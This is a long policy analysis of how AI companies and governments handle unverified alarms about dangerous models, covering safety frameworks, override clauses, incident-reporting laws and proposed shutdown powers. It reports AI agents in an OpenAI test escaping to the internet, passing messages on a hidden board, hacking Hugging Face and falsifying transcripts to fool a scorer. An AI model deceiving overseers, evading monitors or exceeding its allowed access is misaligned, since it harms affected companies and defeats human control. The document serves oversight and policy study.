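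The best-supported objection is that nobody enforces these commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment" not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying that people should hold the company to the policy. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company abandoned commitments, including a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

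He also argues that fear of embarrassment can make an unenforced goal effective, and credits the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak for certain dangerous uses. That is plausible for a goal that staff can work toward for months, but less reassuring for a decision with serious downsides that they must make at short notice, because the embarrassment may come much later or never.

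As a stronger incentive, Mengesha proposes that developers, cloud providers and government agencies file time-stamped response plans with a public authority. They could also post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own triggers were met. Like bonds for witnesses, these would work only if someone could later prove the failure.

### Override clauses

Even a good rule will sometimes require the wrong action. If the data center team can show at 7:15 on Friday evening that the suspicious transfer was a planned move, cutting the connections achieves nothing. An override clause specifies who may set the rule aside and on what terms.

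Overrides help only if the people who use them can tell true reports from false ones fairly well. In the bank case, canceling the suspension after a true report loses $4.95 billion, while canceling it after a false one saves $50 million. If a report has a 2% chance of being true, allowing overrides beats always following the rule only when the person deciding is more than about twice as likely to cancel for a false report as for a true one. An executive who canceled half of all suspensions at random would lose half the rule's expected benefit.

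Aviation and nuclear power have had override clauses for decades, and the AI versions differ from them in an important way.

| Clause | Who may use it | What it permits | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation rule on in-flight emergencies | The pilot in command | Breaking a flight rule as far as the emergency requires | The regulator, in writing, if it asks |
| US nuclear rule on emergencies | Plant staff, if at least a licensed senior operator approves | Departing from the license when public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would do | The regulator, within an hour if the plant departs from its technical specifications |
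| METR's suggested wording for AI developers | The developer | Continuing to build more powerful models because rivals' work is too dangerous | Employees, the board and state authorities |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, when its case for going ahead rests partly on how little risk its models add | The company, if the board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the risk report | Continuing development and release | The public, in a report with redactions |

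Pilots and reactor operators may break a rule to make people safer, but the escape clauses in AI policies let a developer go ahead despite a danger because others are creating similar dangers. Williams and Freund point out that the clause in Anthropic's older policy gave the company an incentive to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding more. Such clauses are about long-term competition, and a rule for incident reports shouldn't copy them.

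The officer on duty should be able to carry out an incident rule alone, but canceling the action should take two people who aren't responsible for the product's revenue. If one of them can't be reached, the action stands. They shouldn't cancel because of lost sales, bad publicity or a rival's gain, since the people who wrote the rule had already taken these into account. They may cancel because of facts the writers couldn't have known, such as the data center's transfer order or news that a hospital's backup has failed.

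Permission to delay is safer than permission to cancel only if the clause limits the total delay. In the bank case, the suspension stopped being worthwhile after about 30 hours, so five delays of six hours each would in effect cancel it without anyone having to cancel it openly. A clause could allow one delay, for a named check with a fixed end time, after which the suspension takes effect.

Whoever overrides the rule should write down the reasons before doing so and send them to an outside body the same day. Publication can wait, because a full account might show forgers which details persuaded the company. Reviewers could also use the written reasons to check whether overrides lead to better decisions than the rule. If only about 2% of reports are true, no company would receive enough true ones to learn this quickly from its own cases, so companies would have to pool their records.

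## What have AI companies committed themselves to do when an alarm arrives?

By the end of 2025, twelve AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published safety frameworks describing how they plan to manage catastrophic risks from their models. Most of their promises are if-then commitments triggered by tests of a model's abilities. The frameworks contain much less about what a company will do when someone claims that a model has already done something dangerous and nobody can tell whether the claim is true.

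### How three frameworks handle an alarm

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8 and was still the latest version on December 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its list. Developers revise these documents often, so later versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks may differ.

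| Question | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets off action? | The company's finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold | Tests that point to a "High" or "Critical" capability; urgent safety news can speed up the review | Early-warning tests that suggest a model is nearing a dangerous capability |
| What evidence is enough? | A "strong argument" that the risk is contained, as a recommendation for the whole industry | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A case that the safeguards have made the risk acceptable |
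| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases also the board and a trust | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; the board can reverse it | Internal councils |
| How fast? | Risk reports every three to six months; "promptly" for staff complaints | No fixed number of hours or days | No fixed number of hours or days |
| What if the evidence is inconclusive? | No fixed action, though Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer | Leadership uses its judgment | The early warning leaves a margin for error in tests |
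| Can an outsider set off the process? | No; staff can report breaches of the policy | No; staff can raise concerns | No set procedure |

Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it can't promise to meet this standard alone, so it keeps the recommendation separate from its own plans. Putting the burden of proof on the developer works well for an unreleased model, because a developer that can't make the argument can hold the model back. But when an incident report arrives, the model is usually already running, and it keeps running unless somebody decides to stop it.

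Companies have sometimes acted on inconclusive tests. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it applied the safeguards for High biological capability although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier. But both companies could keep selling their products with the extra safeguards in place, so they gave up much less revenue than a company would by taking a model offline because of a stranger's report.

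xAI's 2025 framework is unusual in listing steps for an imminent harmful event, including the account suspensions and temporary shutdown that it "may" carry out. Those steps depend on what xAI itself determines, for example that its systems are actively in use in the event. The framework therefore covers incidents, but it leaves open what staff should do in the hours before xAI has determined anything.

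### Why planned tests don't settle an outsider's report

A capability test measures what a model can do under conditions the company chose, whereas the invented Friday message about an escaped model is a claim about what one model did on Thursday night. If last month's tests showed that the model could copy itself to an outside server, the message is more believable, but the company still doesn't know whether it did. The message is less believable if the model failed every test, though the testers may have missed a rare behavior. In both cases someone still has to decide how far to trust three screenshots, and a threshold for test scores doesn't help them do that.

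The schedules are also too slow for an alarm. Anthropic's risk reports describe its models as they were up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic also allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after deciding that an internal model poses much greater risks than earlier ones, and it asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days. These periods are reasonable for judging how capable a model is, but the company that received the Friday message may have only until midnight to act.

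At OpenAI, the danger came from a planned test, ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled the security incident of July 5 did not know that the message board existed or how significant it was. A test score would not have helped them, because it counts solved tasks and the worrying behavior took place outside the tasks.

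Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that, after the attack, some AI safety experts saw it as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the April 2025 framework, that level covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems, and it calls for safeguards even during development. OpenAI's agents did exploit at least two previously unknown flaws at Hugging Face. But a skeptic could reply that Hugging Face is only one company, and that it had left weaknesses a bank would have fixed. An incident can be strong evidence of a capability and still leave room to argue about whether a model has reached a threshold written with tests in mind.

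Anthropic's policy does cover one kind of report, which is a report that the policy itself may have been breached. Employees can make these reports anonymously to any of several recipients, including an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic says it will investigate promptly, protect the reporter from retaliation, and take corrective action if the report is "substantiated". It promises to tell the board promptly about a substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If nobody can substantiate the report, it promises the board only a quarterly update. This is a sensible way to handle a complaint about a skipped procedure, but it is much too slow for a report that a model has escaped. A report of a dangerous event that broke none of the policy's rules might not qualify at all.

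OpenAI's closest thing to a rule for inconclusive evidence is the 30-minute limit it set after the attack. Under that limit, stopping is the default when staff can't show that a severe alert is false. But the limit applies to alerts from OpenAI's own monitoring, and an anonymous letter is harder to trace to a particular test run.

Some of Anthropic's other plans could make reports easier to check. It intends to collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and have AI systems search them for signs of trouble, a goal it calls "eyes on everything". Nonbinding plans from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still published in May, also propose planting fake model weights as bait. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to open such a file, so an alert that somebody had copied it would have a high likelihood ratio. Anthropic also warns that once models can automate AI research, risk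 analysts should consider that the models may have manipulated much of the evidence. Developers need that caution with less capable models too, given the falsified transcripts at OpenAI.

### How the commitments to pause changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, contained the clearest pause commitment. Williams and Freund recount that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. Anthropic loosened the related procedures well before it dropped the promise in February 2026.

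The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was still far from a threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted. It also extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It admitted completing one round three days late.

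The same revision changed the rule most relevant to the Friday message. Under the first policy, a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help would automatically have required stronger safeguards. Anthropic turned this trigger into a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation. It had chosen the original trigger while still working out what the threats were, and it now believed that these abilities, at the level first considered, didn't require the stronger safeguards.

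In the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for no longer promising to pause alone. It wrote that if one developer stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Two commitments to delay remain, and both concern models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost or that have dramatically sped up AI progress:

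- If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

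The required evidence is about rivals, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough of this evidence and will have to use its judgment. It has therefore made no firm promise to stop when it is unsure about both the danger and its competitors.

OpenAI made a related change in April 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirmed that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledged the adjustment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 comparison by the nonprofit SaferAI, warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across the industry, since each company could truthfully say it was no worse than the others. SaferAI also complained that some developers had weakened commitments without clear justification, so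 outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. Anthropic's published list of changes, which gives reasons for most of them, at least partly addresses that complaint.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it was free to pause whenever it thought fit, even if its policy didn't require it. On November 30, it used that freedom to pause the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

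This pause covered releases but not research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The November decision is good evidence that a developer can hold back a product when no rule requires it. But someone who sends Anthropic a warning next month can't use that decision to predict what the company will do.

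### What SaferAI found about escalation

SaferAI scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, which it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have closed many of their gaps by making commitments that at least one competitor had already made.

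The main finding on escalation was that companies avoided committing to specific actions. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. An engineer who found an alarming log could not learn from most of these documents whose approval she needed to stop a model.

Few companies described anyone whose job was to challenge such a decision. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors.

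The frameworks were also weak on the dangers an unexpected report is likely to involve. Most developers scored near zero on looking for risks they hadn't already listed. For loss of control, they typically described research they hoped to do instead of measures they would take. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, which a company needs to know before it can set an action threshold.

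SaferAI graded written commitments, and a company may respond better or worse than its documents suggest. OpenAI, for example, locked away the main model behind the Hugging Face attack because of the incident, without waiting for a capability test to require it. The scoring also involved judgment, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so the 34% doesn't describe the current version. The finding about vague language is more reliable than any particular score, because readers can check the wording themselves.

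### The White House accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

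1. Controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls and monitoring work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

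The accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

The four layers could indirectly improve a company's response to an alarm. An auditor might discover that nobody reads the security alerts at weekends, and a board committee could ask why a team's warning in May never reached the people in charge in July. But none of the layers includes a deadline for acting on a report or a default for reports that stay unresolved. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and they could use those meetings to agree on a deadline and a default.

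Outside evaluators might find out much sooner whether a report is true if they already worked inside the company and could search its logs themselves. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are supposed to have access like an employee's. METR, by contrast, had to ask OpenAI for transcripts and wait weeks for a fuller set. Embedded evaluators would also need permission to tell someone outside the company what they found, or the public would have only the company's word for it.

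### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The most direct attempt to connect outside reports with a company's response came from the dispute over Fable. On June 30, 2026, the day before Fable returned to the public, Anthropic proposed drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Two of the scale's four criteria describe what an attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause real-world harm. The table applies the criteria roughly to Amazon's finding.

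| Criterion | When the score is high | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even experts, beyond what available tools can do | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | One technique works for many kinds of attack | Low, by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponization | It works on the first or second try | Low to moderate; the wording was simple, but the researchers needed several manual steps |
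| Discoverability | The technique is already online | Low at first, and high once the press had printed the wording |

A scale like this would have given officials and Anthropic something specific to argue about on June 12. Capability gain is the most useful criterion, because anyone with access to several models can run the same prompts on each and compare the answers. Breadth takes longer to measure, since testers have to try the technique on many tasks.

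Anthropic's outline did not include a way to combine the four scores, and the choice of method matters. Suppose testers grade a jailbreak from 0 to 10 and give it 9 for capability gain, 2 for breadth, 2 for ease and 1 for discoverability. The average of 3.5 would understate the danger if the one person who knows the technique works for a hostile intelligence service, because the capability gain would then matter most.

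Counting discoverability also means that a serious jailbreak gets a low score while only the developer and the researcher who found it know about it, even though that is the best time to fix it. If the researcher feels ignored, she has an incentive to publish the technique, because that would raise the score.

Anthropic called the scale a work in progress and said it expected to share more details soon. It opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where outside researchers can submit possible jailbreaks of Fable. Outsiders can therefore start a review of one kind of claim, about what someone could make the model do. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. The scale has not become part of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic revised that policy eight days after proposing the scale, and none of the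 five main changes it listed concerns jailbreaks.

### "Upon confirmation of severity"

For the most severe class of jailbreaks, Anthropic said it would immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations "upon confirmation of severity". That condition is reasonable when the reporter supplies prompts the team can try itself.

The condition is harder to meet in Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. The company would need to confirm that the damage was real and that its model had helped cause it. The victims would have much of the evidence, and they might be too busy dealing with the attack to share it. The example also describes harm that has already begun. A jailbreak that could bring down a power grid tomorrow might be just as urgent, but Anthropic hasn't said whether it would treat it that way.

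Anthropic has made no promise about what it will do if confirmation never comes. Its wording allows it to act sooner, and a team that works all night may well do so. But if staff treated confirmation as a requirement, they would need near certainty before taking even a cheap precaution. In the bank case, a company that waited for confirmation and never got it would save the $2.5 million cost of blocking the model's outside connections but lose about $49 million in expected protection.

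Anthropic has described a precaution that could fill this gap. Under its 2024 plans, if engineers couldn't patch a jailbreak at once, they would change the model's standing instructions to reinforce its safety limits, and human reviewers would handle the difficult cases. A company could take the same step while it was still checking whether a report was true, and reverse it the next morning. Some users would find the model more reluctant for a night. The demand for stronger evidence is easier to defend when a company is considering suspending the model.

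## What do laws and government plans require before an emergency order?

A government can require an AI company to report an incident, and it can order the company to stop running a model. A duty to report needs a deadline, and California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have already set theirs. A power to stop a model needs a standard of evidence, so that officials know how sure they must be before they use it. Most of these powers are still proposals, and their sponsors have explained how serious a danger must be more clearly than how likely it must be.

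### Duties to report

Fischer and Presta point out that no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents broke out of a test. American companies' duties therefore come mainly from the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares three state laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow at the start of 2027. In Europe, the AI Act creates the duty to report, and a voluntary code of practice adds detailed deadlines. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

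| Law or code | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents": death or serious injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, serious harm to property | "Without undue delay" |
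| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, other periods for other harms |

The definitions matter more than the deadlines, because a short deadline is useless if the law doesn't cover the event. Gomez and colleagues found that SB 53 covers even the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in that affected 10,000 users and seriously distressed many of them would fall well below that threshold.

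SB 53 has one reporting trigger that doesn't depend on confirmed harm. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception during a test designed to bring it out. This rule is hard to apply to OpenAI's agents, which falsified parts of their transcripts in July. Their test was designed to bring out hacking, not deception, so the exclusion may not cover them. But a lawyer could argue that fooling an automated scorer doesn't make a catastrophe materially more likely. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in the state laws.

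European law has a similar gap. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and disrupted no critical infrastructure, so it arguably wasn't a serious incident under the Act. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

### How sure a company must be before the clock starts

California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers a critical safety incident. The 24-hour deadline applies once the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk. On a natural reading, a company that receives the invented Friday message about an escaped model has discovered only that someone made a claim. It could investigate for a month before either deadline started to run, so investigating slowly would give it more time to report.

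Lawmakers can start the clock sooner, so that a developer can't wait until it is certain before reporting. When New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act, in June 2025, the 72 hours began once a developer had learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Europe's code goes further. Its deadlines run from when a developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and they also apply if the developer suspects with "reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the harm.

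Even these standards probably wouldn't cover a report that is 2% likely to be true, like the warning in the bank case. That may be sensible for a legal duty with fines attached. A company forced to forward every such report would send its regulator about 50 false ones for each true one, creating the flood of weak reports that Takáts describes in banking. But if companies don't forward weak reports, the regulator can't compare them. Three developers might each receive a vague warning about the same attacker and reasonably decide there was nothing to report.

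A deadline that runs from discovery also does nothing about slow discovery, which caused most of the delay in the Australian Medicare case.

### Who else can report, and what protects them

California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from members of the public as well as developers. People filing a report explain on the form why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The author of the Friday message could therefore send the same three screenshots to the state. Officials would have even less to check them against than the company does, because they don't have the network logs.

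The law also protects employees who report certain risks or violations, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is real, so she is still protected if she makes an honest mistake. This standard is lower than the one that triggers the company's own deadline. It should be lower, because an employee usually can't search the records that would show whether she is right.

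But the protection covers mainly employees whose job includes assessing or managing these risks. An engineer in another department who noticed a huge file transfer might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mostly concerns violations of the law. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects people who had reasonable grounds to think their information was true, but it is similarly limited to breaches of EU law. These limits matter because a model can do something dangerous without its developer breaking any rule.

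### The EU inquiry and the White House demand

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. According to Fischer and Presta, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation may settle whether a developer has to report such an attack at all.

If the attack was not a serious incident, OpenAI was also investigated after reporting something it didn't have to, which gives other companies a reason to withhold similar reports. To encourage openness, the code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator can still object to the report itself. Even so, the office has a good reason to insist on detail. OpenAI's first public account left out the message board, and a regulator that accepted a similar account could not have warned other developers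 what to look for.

In October 2026, the day after Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told Axios that AI companies must disclose and fix security incidents involving their models. Its statement, which Aydogan reports, called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement identified no law requiring disclosure, no penalty and no means of enforcement. Large developers may comply anyway, because they want government contracts and remember what happened to Fable in June.

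A bill in Congress would give the duty to report incidents a firmer legal basis. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers of the most advanced models seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents (Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch*, 2026). The department would have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Because the bill includes dangerous capabilities, it would cover a jailbreak that had harmed nobody, like the one Amazon found.

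### The October 2026 federal practices

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies' term "super intelligence" covers models already in use. Their definition of a control incident is much broader than the definitions in the state laws. It covers any significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if nobody is hurt. Under this definition, OpenAI's agents had probably caused a control incident by late June, when they were scanning the internal network and passing messages through the package store.

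The practices also cover near-misses, so that companies pay attention to weak controls before an agent gets past them.

The word "uninstructed" causes trouble in an emergency. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker hid in a web page, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the attack is not primarily a control incident. The same applies to a model with a planted backdoor. The distinction is useful afterward, since engineers repair a hijacked agent differently from one that broke its limits unprompted. But the screenshots in the Friday message would look the same in either case, and the right first step would still be to cut the connection. A company with separate teams for control incidents and cyberattacks could lose an hour deciding which team should respond.

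The agencies advise developers to settle several things before an incident:

- what signs indicate an incident or near-miss, and how to score its severity
- what the company will do in each of a set of defined scenarios, with automatic enforcement
- how outsiders can report incidents and affected companies can send information
- which network addresses agents may reach, and through which channels an agent could copy its own weights

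They also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

The second item is the closest that official US guidance comes to a pre-committed rule. Automatic enforcement suits an alarm from a machine, such as one for a huge transfer to an unapproved address, because the machine can check the condition. A developer would have to write a separate scenario for outside reports, such as an unverified claim that model weights have leaked, because no machine can check whether a stranger's screenshots are genuine. The agencies leave the choice of scenarios to each developer.

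The agencies suggest judging severity by what the agent did and how badly it affected systems inside and outside the company, but they list a common scoring method as future work. Judging either factor requires knowing what happened. If a report is unresolved, a team could score its severity as if it were true and separately estimate how likely it is to be true. If the team combined the two into one number, a likely minor incident might get the same score as an unlikely catastrophe.

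The seventh practice, checking containment before a restart, helps companies when a report remains unresolved. A company that suspended an agent because of the Friday message may never prove that the message was false, but it can restart the agent after showing that its network controls now stop a copy of the weights from leaving.

Federal planning beyond these practices is at an early stage. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine to minimize the damage a failure does to critical services (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). More than 400 people attended a workshop on the subject in May 2026. NIST's bulletin on the results, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists future work that includes updating the government's general guide to cybersecurity incidents and clarifying which responsibilities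 belong to developers, to the companies that deploy their models, and to users.

### Proposed powers to stop a model

No statute gave Lutnick a direct way to take Fable down in June. Since then, state and federal politicians have proposed several.

| Proposal | Who could act | What they could do | Stated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Department of Homeland Security | Order a shutdown | An imminent or catastrophic-risk event, or a system capable of "catastrophic harm", depending on the account |
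| Senate draft, September 2026 | Federal government | Block a model | The model is unsafe |
| California's recommendations, November 18, 2026 | State government | Order an immediate shutdown | An emergency |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 19, 2026 | Federal government | Stop a model | A "serious and immediate danger" |

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned California's recommendations in September. The recitals of State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cite apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products, and agents that worked together to defeat security protocols. The resulting proposals would make companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Pairing the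 two is sensible, because a company needs to have practiced a shutdown before an official orders one. The governor's summary doesn't define an emergency, and the legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law. The governor-elect has promised to work with legislators from January, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released their outline of the SAFE AI Act the next day. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies for violations, and add what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" over dangerous models. The sponsors also promise due process, but don't describe the procedure, and say that states could adopt stronger rules (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).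 They were still asking for advice on the text, so they have time to add a standard of evidence.

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act a week after Hugging Face announced the attack. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced models. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. The piece on Lieu's website ties the shutdown capability to an imminent or catastrophic-risk event, whereas Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes orders against systems "deemed capable" of catastrophic harm. Officials would need evidence that something is happening under an event test, but could act on laboratory results alone under a capability test, which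 several companies' best models might meet at any time.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft Senate negotiators were discussing in September would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. A power to block a release is easier to use well than a power to halt a running service, because nobody depends on the model yet and officials can take longer to weigh the evidence.

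The FRONTIER Act has so far focused on oversight. As introduced in July, it set national standards for audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that vary by developer size (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). After the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The Bureau of AI says the November update adds an Office of AI Security, guaranteed access for independent reviewers inside companies, and wider incident reporting that covers deception by models. The Bureau does not mention any power to shut a model down.

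The update would also introduce civil penalties for near misses. Their effect depends on whether companies are fined for having a near miss or for hiding one. A fine for having one gives companies a reason not to look, so the government loses warnings that come before any harm. Fining companies for hiding near misses is much better for detecting danger because it gives them a reason to report anything that might qualify, though a very large fine could lead to the defensive filing that FinCEN complained about.

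### How likely must the danger be?

The Bureau of AI objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" are judgments, not measurements. Most legal standards are judgments too, and they can work if they cover the right questions. But this phrase doesn't specify how likely the harm must be, because "serious" describes how bad it would be and "immediate" describes how soon it would come.

In the bank case, officials could fairly disagree about whether the words "serious and immediate danger" cover a 2% chance of $5 billion in damage. One could say they do, because that chance justifies a suspension that costs $50 million, while another could say there was no danger, since the report was 98% likely to be false.

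The familiar standards of proof that lawmakers could borrow from the courts fit emergency orders badly. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. If officials had to meet that test before suspending the bank model, they would have to leave it running at a 40% chance of danger, even though the expected damage is $2 billion. A 50% test is right only for an action that costs half as much as the harm it averts. With no minimum, officials could suspend the model on a 0.01% chance of danger, spending $50 million to avert an expected $500,000 in damage.

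A statute could do better, even without specifying a number, by requiring officials to weigh the probability and size of the harm against the burden the order would put on users, and to write down their estimate of each. A court could then review whether the estimates were reasonable when officials made them, even if the report later proved false.

### Shutting down first and going to court later

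Civil libertarians have good reason to distrust a shutdown that takes effect before a judge has seen the evidence. The company and its users lose the model immediately, and winning in court months later may help them little. Officials could also use the power against a company they dislike and cite safety as the reason. Because people use these models to write, research and publish, an order against a general-purpose model interferes with much lawful expression. American courts are very reluctant to let officials stop a publication in advance, though they have not settled how far that protection extends to what a model writes.

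A court can't always act within the decision window. If an agent is copying itself to outside machines and will finish in three hours, a hearing next week would be too late. US law has long allowed officials to act before a hearing in emergencies. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago seize poultry that its health inspectors thought had rotted, because the owner could sue afterward. In 1981 it upheld a law under which federal inspectors could immediately halt a surface mine that endangered the public.

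The mining law limited inspectors' power in ways that the announcements of the AI proposals don't yet describe. An order had to be based on a federal inspection of the mine. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days. An order to stop mining lapsed after 30 days unless officials held a hearing. Lutnick's order in June had no such limits.

So the reply justifies acting before a court does, but only for about as long as it takes to reach one. It also works better for mines than for AI models, because a judge can understand a photograph of an unstable slope, while the evidence about a model may be secret, highly technical or held by the company that wants the order lifted. If the government could withhold its evidence from the company's lawyers, a fast hearing would offer little protection.

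### Emergency plans in China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for mass monitoring and prevention, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued a guide for companies that provide generative AI. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. It divides incident management into the four phases that China uses for other disasters: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

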